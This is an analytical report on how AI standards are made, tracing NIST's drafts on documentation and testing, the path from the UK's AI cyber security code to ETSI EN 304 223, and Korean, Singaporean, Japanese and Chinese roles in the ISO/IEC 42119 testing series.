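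The original topic could have included whole AI systems. NIST reported substantial interest in systems but narrowed the topic to datasets and models, because researchers had studied system documentation less thoroughly and fewer organisations had tried it.

The full public draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It begins with the possible effects of documentation. For example, details of a model's evaluation can help a customer decide whether to use it, but can also help an attacker. The draft then gives advice on producing documentation, such as starting early and sharing the work among several people. The templates come last, with seven main fields for a dataset and eight for a model.

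In 2025, NIST recommended that developers provide all of the fields. The 2026 model template requires only the field that identifies the model, recommends governance, and makes the other six optional. But its rules on structure are stricter. If a developer publishes information that belongs in one of the fields, that information must appear or be referenced there.

#### What a model developer would disclose

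Anyone can write a "profile" that adapts a template to a particular use. A profile can add fields or make optional ones mandatory, but it cannot relax the template's own requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile for models, which is more detailed and somewhat stricter than the template:

| Main field | Examples of what to disclose | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|---|
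| Identifying descriptors | Name, short description, developer, release date | Required |
| Intended use | Tasks, known limitations, unsuitable uses | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, owners | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| Design | Architecture, performance targets | Recommended |
| Training | Training methods, datasets | Recommended |
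| Evaluation | Methods, results, outside evaluations, risks | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incident reports, plans for retirement | Recommended |
| Governance | Policies followed, reviews, funding | Recommended |

"Required" applies to the main field, not necessarily to each example. A company that sells access to a language model would have to identify the model, describe it briefly, and give the licence terms and the documentation's version number. It would also have to give any planned retirement date and any credits the licence requires. It could leave out the model's training data and evaluation results and still claim to conform.

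The dataset profile requires an analysis of risks and impacts if people have publicly documented harm from the same dataset or a similar one. The model profile only recommends the analysis in the same situation. NIST may change this, since it asked reviewers whether any field should have a different status.

The draft's requirements are weak, so as it stands it would do more to organise what developers disclose than to make them disclose more. The templates could still be useful. Buyers could compare models more easily if most developers put the same information in the same places, and a certification scheme could require the recommended fields.

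### What commenters objected to

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, criticised the decision to leave out whole systems. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. For instance, a chatbot may depend on a separate filter to block dangerous answers. NIST's definition of a model excludes the filter, so a complete description of the model could omit it.

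NIST left systems out of the July 2026 draft and deferred them to future work. It said there was too little literature to base a standard on. It also said it had found no principled way to include some components without having to include the whole system, and asked reviewers to suggest one.

CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, which weakens NIST's point about the literature. NIST's other reason, that organisations have less experience documenting systems, is stronger, because a research framework can exist long before anyone knows whether it works in practice.

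CDT also wanted clearer advice on what to document first and how to adapt the templates to an organisation's size and resources. The July draft lets organisations adapt the templates through profiles and advises them to match the work to their resources. It has no completed examples yet, though NIST says commenters want them and has asked what kind would help.

Business groups were more favourable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the attention to different audiences and thought public documentation could benefit from more standardisation. It called NIST's work with industry on such early texts essential to American leadership in AI.

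Responding to the TEVV outline, Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than 2 million public AI models, objected that evaluation also includes work outside TEVV, such as benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The disagreement may be partly about words, since NIST already used "evaluation" as the umbrella term and counted benchmarking among its methods. NIST has not published a full TEVV draft that would show whether it changed its approach.

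Amironesei and Dunietz refer to comments only in general terms and don't say who asked for which change, so outsiders can't tell whether the documentation templates became more flexible because companies asked for this or because NIST's staff preferred it.

### What has to happen before either text becomes a standard

NIST first has to finish the documentation draft. It accepted comments until 16 September 2026 and said the next version might be the final one. The July text still lacked an introduction and a bibliography, and NIST was considering an annex on how the document relates to other ISO/IEC standards.

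NIST plans to send the finished text to INCITS/AI, the US mirror committee, which will decide whether to propose it to SC 42 as a new project. If SC 42's member countries accept the proposal, the text goes through ordinary drafting, comments and ballots, and the experts can rewrite any of it. The TEVV draft would take the same route.

In both 2025 outlines, NIST said it would have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national body. By July 2026, it expected to "contribute heavily" to the ISO process while being "just one voice among many".

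The newer wording is more realistic. A working group could reject NIST's draft, but if it doesn't, NIST will have set the starting scope, structure and many of the terms, which a typical contributor cannot do.

The pilot should at least make NIST's influence easier to trace. If SC 42 publishes a standard based on one of NIST's drafts, anyone with a copy can compare it with the dated public draft. They would still have to set aside what NIST took from elsewhere, including the account of verification from ISO 9000 and the definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989.

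#### Where the drafts stand in late 2026

NIST's project page, updated on 14 August 2026, listed the documentation text as an initial public draft and the TEVV text as an outline. There is no known public record that NIST has since submitted either text, or that INCITS/AI or SC 42 has accepted one. NIST could have sent the documentation draft to INCITS/AI in the autumn without announcing it, but SC 42 is unlikely to have approved a project so soon.

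### Has the pilot saved any time?

NIST took 16 months to get from the launch to a public draft on documentation. As a rough comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 went from an advisory group to the committee draft stage in about 23 months. The documentation draft has already taken more than 20 months and may not have been proposed yet.

A zero draft can save the most time at the working draft stage, which took about a year for ISO/IEC 42001. A standard would still have to go through the votes and later rounds of comment.

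Suppose SC 42 accepted the documentation draft in mid-2027 and immediately treated it as a committee draft. If the remaining stages took about 27 months, as they did for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard would come out in autumn 2029. That would be four and a half years after the pilot began. ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years from the advisory group to publication.

The actual result could be better. NIST had to work out a new process as well as write the drafts, so a second round might go faster. Countries may also raise fewer objections to a text that has already had public comment. And if the time is counted from when SC 42 registers the project, as in ISO's own timetable, the standard could look quick because NIST did much of the work beforehand. Dunietz doesn't claim success yet, and describes NIST as "excited to see whether" the process can speed up and broaden standards work.

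The pilot has done more to broaden participation, although NIST has not published how many people commented or how many of them were new to standards. A digital rights group and an open-source AI company could both criticise the texts without joining a committee. They will lose that easy access once SC 42 takes over. Countries that had little part in the pilot will also have a say then, and may reopen questions that NIST's commenters thought they had settled.

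## Which UK government work became a standard, and was it the AI Security Institute's?

The UK government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI became a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, in December 2025, with its wording almost unchanged. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The AI Security Institute is part of DSIT, but no known public record shows that it helped write either the code or the standard.

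### Who does what in Britain

BSI is the UK's member of ISO and IEC, and its committee ART/1 forms the UK position on SC 42's drafts. BSI also represents the UK in CEN and CENELEC and is the national member of ETSI.

In June 2026 the UK government published *Shaping Tomorrow*, its strategy for digital standards from 2026 to 2030. The strategy lists the British bodies involved and their responsibilities. The table gives the ones that matter most for AI and adds the AI Security Institute, which is not on that list.

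| Body | Main job | Part in AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| BSI | National standards body | Holds the British vote and runs ART/1 |
| National Physical Laboratory (NPL) | Measurement science | Runs the AI Standards Hub with BSI and the Alan Turing Institute |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research on data science and AI | Runs the AI Standards Hub with BSI and NPL |
| DSIT | Policy on digital technology | Leads the government's approach and wrote the cyber security code |
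| NCSC | Technical authority for cyber security | Writes security guidance and works with DSIT on related standards |
| AI Security Institute | Evaluation of advanced AI models | No role given in the strategy |

The AI Standards Hub tracks standards and holds events where people can learn about a draft and comment on it. It does not vote or write standards itself.

### From guidelines to a European standard

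The text began as advice from cyber agencies. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA, the American cyber security agency, published guidelines for secure AI system development. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, so even the starting point was not purely British.

DSIT planned early on to turn this advice into a standard. In *The UK Government's Approach to the Cyber Security of AI*, Deacon (2024) told an ETSI conference on 5 February that DSIT would build a code of practice from the NCSC's guidelines, then consult on the code and the use of an international standard.

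On 15 May 2024, DSIT opened the UK government's consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. It included a draft code with 12 principles, and DSIT said it intended to submit an updated version to ETSI that September. In a survey DSIT had commissioned of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI. A literature review it had commissioned from the company Mindgard found 45 different recommendations already published in 67 sources.

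DSIT received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a code followed by a global standard, according to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding rules immediately. Of the organisations that gave their location, 54% were British and only 7% came from elsewhere in Europe, a small share for a text that would become a European standard.

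The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, with a new thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models safely. Many respondents had asked for more help with applying the code, so DSIT also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos. The guide gives examples for cases such as a shop's chatbot and a software company's fraud detection system.

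DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published two documents that spring:

- ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a technical specification numbered TS 104 223, appeared in April, less than three months after the code.
- ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a technical report numbered TR 104 128, followed in May. It grew out of the guide by Sotiropoulos.

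A European standard also needs a vote by national standards organisations, and the process for this one ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes how DSIT, BSI and the AI Standards Hub gathered British views during that time, including at an online session on 6 November. DSIT, which had largely written the text, was therefore also helping to organise the British response to it.

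ETSI adopted the standard on the last day of the process. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the specification's title but is numbered EN 304 223. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Slovenia published its edition on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

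EN 304 223 is voluntary. The NCSC wanted a European standard partly for alignment with the EU AI Act, according to its slides *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. But ETSI's adoption of EN 304 223 does not make it a harmonised standard. Following it would give a company a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the European Commission referenced it in the Official Journal.

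The European standard was published less than 19 months after the call for views, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years from registration to publication. ETSI had an easier job because DSIT brought it a text that the public had already commented on. NIST hopes its zero drafts will give SC 42 a similar head start.

### How much of the British text survived?

The code sorts its 13 principles into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI kept all 13 principles in the same order. The main change to their titles was to replace "your" with "the", as in "Secure the infrastructure".

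Under the principles, the code has 72 separate provisions. Each of them has a counterpart in TS 104 223 and in EN 304 223. The provision on threat modelling, which means working out how somebody might attack a system, can be followed all the way from the NCSC's guidelines:

| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines, November 2023 | Threat modelling could consider attacks specific to AI as well as ordinary ones, and the effects on users and society if a component fails |
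| Draft code, May 2024 | Developers and system operators shall model threats as part of managing risk, with the NCSC's advice printed underneath |
| Final code, January 2025 | They shall analyse threats and manage security risks. Threat modelling should address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning |
| TS 104 223, April 2025 | Same wording as the final code |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | Same wording as the final code |

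"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. DSIT therefore made part of the NCSC's optional advice a requirement, and ETSI did not change DSIT's version.

Some wording in the ETSI documents dates from the May 2024 draft of the code. The draft recommends that developers help system operators deal with model changes, for example through "preview access via beta-testing and versioned APIs". The same sentence is in the final code and both ETSI documents.

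#### Leftovers in the standard

Matching provisions could in theory come from a common source, since the code drew on a lot of published advice. Leftovers and mistakes are harder to explain that way, and EN 304 223 has several from the British text:

- Its definition of end-users explains that the group exists because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on developers and others. EN 304 223 is not a code, and a reader who did not know its history could not tell which code this means.
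- It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. DSIT probably meant "indirectly affected".
- One provision refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for material on open source, but that clause has none.

The May 2024 draft had a pointer to the corresponding principle, similar to the third leftover, but DSIT removed it from the final code. ETSI therefore seems to have worked partly from an earlier version. This fits DSIT's plan to submit the text in September 2024. On the day DSIT published the final code, its web page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) already gave the number of the future ETSI specification.

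If the two texts overlapped in this way, ETSI's experts may have suggested some of the changes DSIT made between May 2024 and January 2025. Wording that was already in the May 2024 draft is the safest to credit to the British government.

#### What changed at each stage

The consultation changed the text far more than ETSI did. DSIT added the principle on disposal. It also replaced the term "data controllers" with "data custodians", because "data controllers" has a specific meaning in data protection law. Some details were relaxed. For example, the draft required organisations to review their AI security training material at least every six months, but the final code requires only regular review.

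ETSI's committee mainly adapted the code for use outside Britain. It changed "UK consumers" to "consumers", removed a reference to British data protection guidance, and added notes on how the code's roles of developer and system operator relate to the roles in the EU AI Act. The standard's requirements are British, but ETSI replaced the central definition. DSIT had defined AI in terms of tasks that typically require human intelligence, and the standard instead uses SC 42's definition of an "AI system" from ISO/IEC 22989.

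The 72 provisions did not change between TS 104 223 and EN 304 223, and the main difference is in the references. TS 104 223 lists 21 outside documents as normative references, which makes them "necessary for the application" of the specification. They include the NCSC's guidelines, NIST's AI RMF 1.0 and its superseded second draft, and frameworks from companies such as Cisco, Google and OpenAI. In EN 304 223 all of these are informative, so nobody has to follow them to conform.

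The change makes sense because DSIT had listed these documents in its code only to point out links with other work, and no provision in TS 104 223 specifies which parts of them to apply. ETSI probably put them in the wrong list. A normative reference is usually good evidence that a committee adopted the cited document's content, but these 21 are an exception.

EN 304 223 is a second example, after ISO/IEC 42001, of a standard that refers to NIST's AI RMF. NIST has written that such standards exist but did not name any. EN 304 223 cites the framework under one of its 13 principles, on raising awareness of threats, and cites NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, under the principle on managing threats. It cites the NCSC's guidelines under seven principles.

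It is unclear whether the national bodies asked for the change to the references or ETSI made it while preparing the draft for the vote. ETSI's announcement, carried by TelecomTV as *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*, describes the standard as "extensively reviewed" and approved by national vote. If the review was extensive, it still did not change the requirements. The national bodies may have been satisfied with them, or may have had little opportunity to do more than vote yes or no.

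### ETSI's statement on who wrote the precursor

ETSI at first gave Britain little credit for TS 104 223. Its announcement on 23 April 2025 promoted the specification's 13 principles and 72 provisions as an international benchmark (ETSI, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) noted that the announcement did not mention Britain's role, although the specification looked identical to the British code.

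Two days later the magazine added a statement from an ETSI spokesperson, who said the specification "would not be possible" without the collaboration of DSIT and the NCSC, "who wrote the precursor guidance". The spokesperson also called their work and advice "foundational" to the specification.

This is unusually good evidence, because ETSI was crediting someone else for a document it had just presented as its own. ETSI had reason to be polite to a government it works with, and it was responding to an awkward article. But in slides for a workshop in Poland, Cadzow, the chair of the responsible committee, had also described the specification as based on the British consultation.

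A dated public draft, matching wording and a witness from ETSI's side all suggest that ETSI's standard drew on the British text. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the public record for NIST's work in SC 42. It doesn't show what ETSI would have done without the British text. ETSI's committee on securing AI already existed and might have written its own baseline requirements, though probably later and in different words.

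ETSI (2026) again left Britain out when it announced the European standard, EN 304 223, in January, crediting "international organisations, government bodies" and experts in general. The British government, however, presents the standard in its digital standards strategy as a success for DSIT and the NCSC and as evidence of British leadership.

Anyone repeating the comparison should use the January 2025 version of the code. DSIT has promised to update the code to mirror ETSI's text, and techUK expected the update soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). After that, a match could just mean that DSIT had copied ETSI.

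### Did the AI Security Institute help?

According to public accounts of the code, DSIT developed it with input from the NCSC and international partners, and consulted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, about how it fit with data protection guidance. DSIT, the NCSC and the ICO also reviewed the implementation guide. Neither ETSI's statement nor Hall's account mentions the AI Security Institute.

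DSIT's call for views mentions the institute as background, listing its three functions as evaluating advanced AI, driving research on AI safety and helping people exchange information. In the foreword to the government's response, the minister mentions the institute in connection with planned legislation, separate from the code, on the most powerful AI systems.

The code's scope would explain why the institute had little to do with it. DSIT limited the work to cyber security risks *to* AI systems and left out wider safety issues and risks *from* AI. Under the code, for example, a developer has to protect a model's confidential training data from theft. The institute's evaluators are more likely to ask whether the model would help somebody attack a hospital's computers. The NCSC was the natural adviser on risks to AI systems. In a letter published by Parliament, DSIT calls the NCSC the national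 technical authority for cyber security, "including AI", and says the institute builds on its expertise.

The two subjects overlap in testing. The May 2024 draft recommended red teaming or other adversarial testing, benchmarking and, where possible, independent external evaluation. The final code keeps independent security testers but no longer mentions red teaming or benchmarking. Red teaming and benchmarking were the parts of the draft closest to the institute's work, and neither reached the standard.

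The institute could still have commented privately. Its staff work for DSIT, and a department does not normally publish one team's comments on another team's draft. Any wording the institute contributed to the code would appear in the public record as DSIT's. Private comments are hard to rule out, but that is not evidence that the institute contributed.

The government does name the institute as a partner in some other security work. In January 2026 DSIT, the institute and the NCSC announced joint research on secure AI infrastructure and asked for views on the subject, according to the trade association techUK (2026). That work could lead to a standard, as the 2024 consultation led to EN 304 223, and the institute would then have a documented role in it from the start.

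#### One citation

Neither TS 104 223 nor EN 304 223 includes the institute in its reference list. ETSI's accompanying guide, TR 104 128, lists Inspect, the institute's free software for evaluating large language models, among at least 140 references. The entries around it are mostly other testing resources, including one from NIST.

The citation is weak evidence of influence on standards. It is an informative reference in a technical report that sets no requirements, and the report's text began with a consultant working for DSIT. A company can follow EN 304 223 without using Inspect.

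#### Seats on committees

The institute has no seat of its own in SC 42, so its staff could take part only through BSI, on ART/1 or in a working group. At ETSI, they could probably attend as part of DSIT's delegation.

No public account of the code or the ETSI standard lists anyone from the institute as a member of these committees. It is easy to check whether the institute belongs to ART/1, because BSI's standards normally include a note that BSI will supply a list of the responsible committee's member organisations on request. Membership alone would not show that the institute had changed a draft.

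#### The digital standards strategy

The strategy does not mention the institute, even in its list of 14 British agencies and organisations, which includes regulators, the foreign ministry and the patent office.

The government more likely left the institute off the list because, in June 2026, it did not regard standards as one of the institute's main jobs than because DSIT's entry already covered it. The Regulatory Innovation Office is also part of DSIT, and it has a separate entry. Individual staff at the institute could still work on standards.

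The strategy may make British contributions easier to trace. The government plans to assess and monitor British participation in standards work and to report publicly on its progress every year. If these reports named the agency, the standard and the change it obtained, they would answer most of the questions that are now hard to settle, but the strategy does not commit the government to that level of detail.

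#### The OECD's entry

One public source does describe the institute as working on SC 42's standards. In July 2026, an OECD analyst added an entry on the institute to the OECD's database of AI policies. The entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists "contributing to international AI safety standards" among the institute's core activities, through four channels: the network of safety institutes, the OECD, SC 42, and the G7 and G20.

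The claim is plausible, but the entry cites no source for it and gives no project number, document, date or name.

There are two other reasons not to rely on the entry. Only one of the four channels, SC 42, writes standards in the strict sense. The analyst evidently used "standards" loosely, to include principles and shared testing practices, and may have added SC 42 to a general list of international forums. The entry also gets at least one date wrong, putting the institute's change of name in January 2025 instead of February.

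The entry is therefore a reason to look for a contribution to SC 42, but it is weaker evidence than NIST's list of projects, which at least identifies the standards. Finding a named expert from the institute in a working group would make the claim credible.

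## Who wrote the international standards for testing AI?

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a Korean state body, led work on the first finished part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI and edits the part on red teaming. Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of ETRI, but no known public record shows that it contributed to either text. Singapore's digital regulator proposed the part on generative AI. China claims to have led far more AI standards than either country, though its total is hard to check.

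### The parts of the series

SC 42 develops the series partly through a joint group with SC 7, the software engineering committee. NIST is among the contributors.

| Part | Subject | Stage | What it offers a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published 3 November 2025 | Rules for choosing tests by risk, running them and documenting them |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, not yet published in August 2026 | Guidance on mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation |
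| 7 | Red teaming | Early draft, due December 2027 | Guidance on planning, running and reporting attacks on a system |
| 8 | Generative AI that takes and produces text | Early draft | Requirements and guidance on assessing quality and safety, and on interpreting the results |
| 10 and 11 | Ontology; benchmarks | Planned by ETRI | Not yet settled |

Parts 2, 3, 7 and 8 are technical specifications, not full International Standards. ETRI and the Singaporean government call their documents "international standards", which is common but overstates their status.

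Part 3 has had the most trouble. The first vote on its final draft closed on 12 September 2025, and the text went back to the committee in October, according to the draft's project record (ISO, 2025). ISO registered a second final draft for approval on 6 February 2026. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, has said that part 3 advanced to the publication stage, but ISO (2026) was still selling it as a draft in August.

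### How part 2 builds on older software testing

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series covers all kinds of software testing. Its first four parts deal with concepts, processes, documentation and techniques for designing tests. Part 2 of the AI series explains how to apply these four parts to AI and adds what they lack.

To conform to the AI document, a company must also follow two older standards. In part 2, ISO (2025) requires testers to follow 29119-2 when they test an AI system and 29119-3 when they document the results.

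Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Under part 2, its testers would:

1. **Identify the risks.** They would look at the system's data, model, inputs, outputs and decisions, and at how the supplier developed it. One risk might be that the training images came mostly from younger patients.
2. **Rank them.** A missed pneumonia is more serious than a slow response, so it would rank higher unless it was much less likely.
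3. **Choose how to deal with each one.** For the training images, they might check how well the data represent the hospital's patients. Some risks call for something other than a test, such as a backup plan.
4. **Run the tests and record them**, using the processes and documents from the 29119 series.

Ordinary software testing starts with small units of code, then checks whether the units work together, then tests the whole system, and finally checks whether users can accept it. Part 2 adds two levels after the unit tests. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, and model testing checks the model itself for properties such as accuracy and bias. If a system contains several models, each one goes through both levels.

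Testers also have to think about what happens after the system goes into use. If the hospital buys a new scanner, its images may differ from those the model was trained on, and the model may make more mistakes. Part 2 calls this concept drift and describes periodically repeating the model tests as essential.

Each organisation chooses tests based on its own view of its risks, so two hospitals could both follow part 2 and run quite different tests on the same product. This makes the document usable for many kinds of AI, but people can learn little about how well a system performed from an organisation's claim to have followed it.

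#### What was new

Some of part 2's content predates it. Part 2 describes risk-based testing as a core concept of the 29119 series, although Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'... "Achievement After Five Years* credits ETRI with introducing it. SC 7 had also published a technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), five years earlier. Part 2's more likely additions to the series are the two extra test levels and the specialist tests that go with them.

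Part 2 credits its definition of risk to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a much older guide to safety in standards, and not to NIST. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a negative event. This is close to NIST's definition in the AI RMF and unlike the "effect of uncertainty" in ISO/IEC 42001, so it could be mistaken for a sign of NIST's influence.

### What part 3 adds to testing

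Part 3 covers checks that complement testing. **Formal methods** use mathematics to prove that a system has some property, for instance that no small change to an image can alter the model's answer, whereas a test can only try some of the possible changes. These proofs are most useful where a failure could kill somebody, and other standards already recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems.

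**Simulation** lets a developer test conditions that would be dangerous or impractical to create. The draft uses self-driving cars to show why this is difficult. Developers have tested them on roads where nearly all the other drivers are human, but the cars may later share the road with many other autonomous vehicles. It can then be hard to know the correct result of a test in advance.

Evaluation includes statistical analysis and benchmarks. The draft has an annex on benchmarking and another on calibration, which concerns whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right.

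Unlike part 2, part 3 describes approaches and gives guidance but does not specify one method for all AI systems. A developer would still have to decide which property to prove, which conditions to simulate and what score is good enough.

### ETRI's part in part 2

ETRI says its researcher Jeon Jonghong first proposed part 2 and edited it with Stuart Reid, a British specialist in software testing. Reid is technical director of STA Testing Consulting, which ETRI describes as one of its start-up companies.

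A proposal and an editorship together are stronger evidence than NIST's list of projects it has "contributed" to, because they identify a person and two specific roles. But the account comes from ETRI, which has an incentive to emphasise its own part. The Korean press coverage is based on ETRI's announcement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

ETRI says the work took more than five years. A project on the same subject was at the pre-draft stage in January 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831*. This was probably part 2 under an earlier number. Its scope then covered test techniques and how they fit into an AI system's life cycle, and did not mention risk. The published scope puts risk first. The public record doesn't show whether the editors, another expert or a national body changed the emphasis.

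ETRI credits funding for the work to two projects on international standards for evaluating AI-based medical devices, which ran from September 2020 to December 2025 under a programme supported by Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. The work may have been able to last so long because the ministry already had to deal with AI products that needed testing.

Part 2 takes its definition of "data quality" from ISO/IEC 5259-1 and cites it as the source. ETRI also led that earlier standard, the overview in a series on data quality for machine learning, with its researcher Ha Suwook as project leader. Text from one ETRI-led project therefore reached another, although ISO/IEC 5259-1 was by then the committee's own document, and any editor could have cited it.

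### Did Korea's AI Safety Institute help?

ETRI hosts the Korea AI Safety Institute, but lists it separately, alongside its research laboratories and divisions. ETRI's standards researchers are in a different unit from the institute, and Jeon works in the Standards Research Division. The institute's *Organization* page shows three sections, which cover policy and international collaboration, safety frameworks and evaluation, and research. Standards are not among the tasks listed for any of them.

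The institute was too late to shape the main choices in part 2. It opened in November 2024, and the draft had reached at least the committee draft stage by June 2024. The final vote opened on 9 June 2025 (ISO, 2025), seven months after the institute's launch. Its staff could have suggested changes in between, but there is no known record that they did.

Part 7, on red teaming, is a better test because ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025, when the institute already existed, and because red teaming is much closer to the institute's own work. In August 2025, ETRI announced its partners on red teaming: Asan Medical Center, a Seoul hospital with which it was developing red-team methods for healthcare, and a consortium that included STA, Naver, Upstage, SelectStar, KT and LG AI Research. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* lists these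 partners but does not mention the institute.

The institute also had few staff to spare, with only six working on technical evaluation in September 2026, as Kim (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea. It had kept the results of its model evaluations private since its launch and agreed only in June 2026 to start publishing them gradually, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). While the results were private, experts from other countries would have found them hard to use.

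On the available evidence, the credit belongs to ETRI's standards researchers, not the safety institute. Jeon could still have asked the institute's evaluators for informal advice without anybody announcing it, and the two groups have the same employer.

### Are there traces of safety institutes in the red-teaming draft?

The draft of part 7 is not public, so nobody outside the committee can check it for an institute's methods. According to its public scope, part 7 will define terms, help testers identify risks and possible kinds of attack, and explain how to plan, carry out and report a red-teaming exercise. It will follow the processes in the 29119 series "as appropriate" and apply to all types of AI system.

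This scope leaves limited room for what safety institutes do best. For example, a procedure for checking whether a model would help with a cyberattack would be too specialised for a document that must also apply to an X-ray system or a bank's credit model. An institute's more general lessons, such as how much time and access to give testers, would fit better, but many companies have learned similar lessons, so the source would be hard to identify.

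*Standardization Trends on Safety and Trustworthiness Technology for Advanced AI* (Jeon, 2024), which surveyed the field about six months before the red-teaming project began, offers some indirect evidence. Jeon thought the field lacked established standards and good engineering practice for assessing the safety of advanced models. The paper's discussion of risk management refers to NIST's AI RMF, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, a Chinese proposal to SC 42, British and American guidance on medical devices, and an academic list of 314 risk categories, but does not name a safety institute as the source of a method.

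The survey shows what the future editor considered important in late 2024, when the first safety institutes were about a year old and Korea's had not yet opened. It doesn't show what went into the draft, since Jeon may have used later material from the institutes and other experts in the working group may have contributed their own material.

At the end of August 2026, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a record from the German national body DIN, still listed part 7 as an approved project. The next useful evidence will probably come when ISO releases a final draft, which might cite Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, or contain a distinctive procedure that an institute published first.

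The visible outside influence on the series so far comes from benchmark makers. Parts 2 and 3 cite MLCommons benchmarks, and part 3's list of abbreviations includes HELM, Stanford researchers' framework for evaluating language models. MLCommons is also contributing to part 8, where it wants to help define what makes a benchmark useful.

### Singapore and Japan

The evidence for Singapore's role in part 8 is a government announcement, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). IMDA, which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, and EnterpriseSG, the national enterprise agency, published it on 20 April, the day SC 42 began a meeting in Singapore with more than 250 experts. They state that Singapore put forward part 8 and that it builds on two IMDA products: AI Verify, a testing toolkit, and a "Starter Kit" for testing applications based on large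 language models.

Part 8 covers systems, such as chatbots, that write replies to typed requests. ISO describes its subject as quality assessment, including safety, using methods such as red teaming. It is meant to build on part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, which defines metrics for language processing. Part 7 is also unfinished, so a change to it could force the editors of part 8 to revise their text.

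The project predates the announcement. The final draft of part 2, from June 2025, already listed part 8 and described it in almost the same words ISO uses now. IMDA and EnterpriseSG do not name an editor or say which passages came from IMDA's products. Once ISO publishes part 8, a comparison with the Starter Kit would show how much of the kit reached the standard.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute appears in the announcement, but in a separate paragraph about the country's wider efforts to make AI trustworthy. As in Korea, the government body with a documented role is older than the AI institute. IMDA and EnterpriseSG also say that Singapore supplied real examples of AI use for ISO/IEC TR 24030, a technical report that collects such examples.

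Japan's clearest role in SC 42 is running WG 4, the working group on use cases and applications. Fumi Maruyama convenes the group and is named on a proposal for guidance on the quality of generative AI output. The proposal does not give Maruyama's employer, so it isn't evidence that a Japanese public body, or Japan's AI Safety Institute, was involved.

### What does it mean to lead a standard?

A country can "lead" a project by proposing it or by supplying the editor, the working group's convenor or the project leader, who organises the work. One person may hold more than one of these roles. ISO and IEC rules require project leaders to set aside their national point of view, so they are not supposed to put a country's preferences into the text.

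The WG 4 proposal shows how the jobs can be spread across countries. The form, which follows ISO's procedure for new projects, lists the working group, under Maruyama, as the proposer. The proposed project leader is Shrikant Bhat, who has an Indian email address at ABB, a Swiss-based engineering company. If the project succeeds, Japan could fairly claim credit through the convenor and India through the project leader.

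The proposer also names a project leader on the form, before the committee has accepted the project. A country can therefore be "leading" a standard that is only an outline or that members later reject.

#### China's 78 standards

In November 2026 China claimed to have led 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational, through its standards agencies and institutes. These cannot all be published SC 42 documents, because the committee had published only 43 by June. Even if the count included the committee's 49 unfinished projects, China would have had to lead 78 of 92, or about 85%, which is not credible given that Korea, Singapore, the United States and others lead projects of their own.

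China must therefore be counting work in other bodies as well, probably including the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that also writes standards. The claim could be accurate on that basis, but it would not be comparable with ETRI's claim about a single document in SC 42. "Foundational" is also ambiguous, since it could mean standards for terms and management, as in the name of SC 42's WG 1, or any standard that applies to many industries.

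China is active in SC 42. In 2024 the convenor of WG 5, which covers computational approaches, was from China, and Jeon reports that China proposed guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. This may be the project that became ISO/IEC 25568, which NIST lists among its own contributions. If so, China's leadership and NIST's contribution concern the same text.

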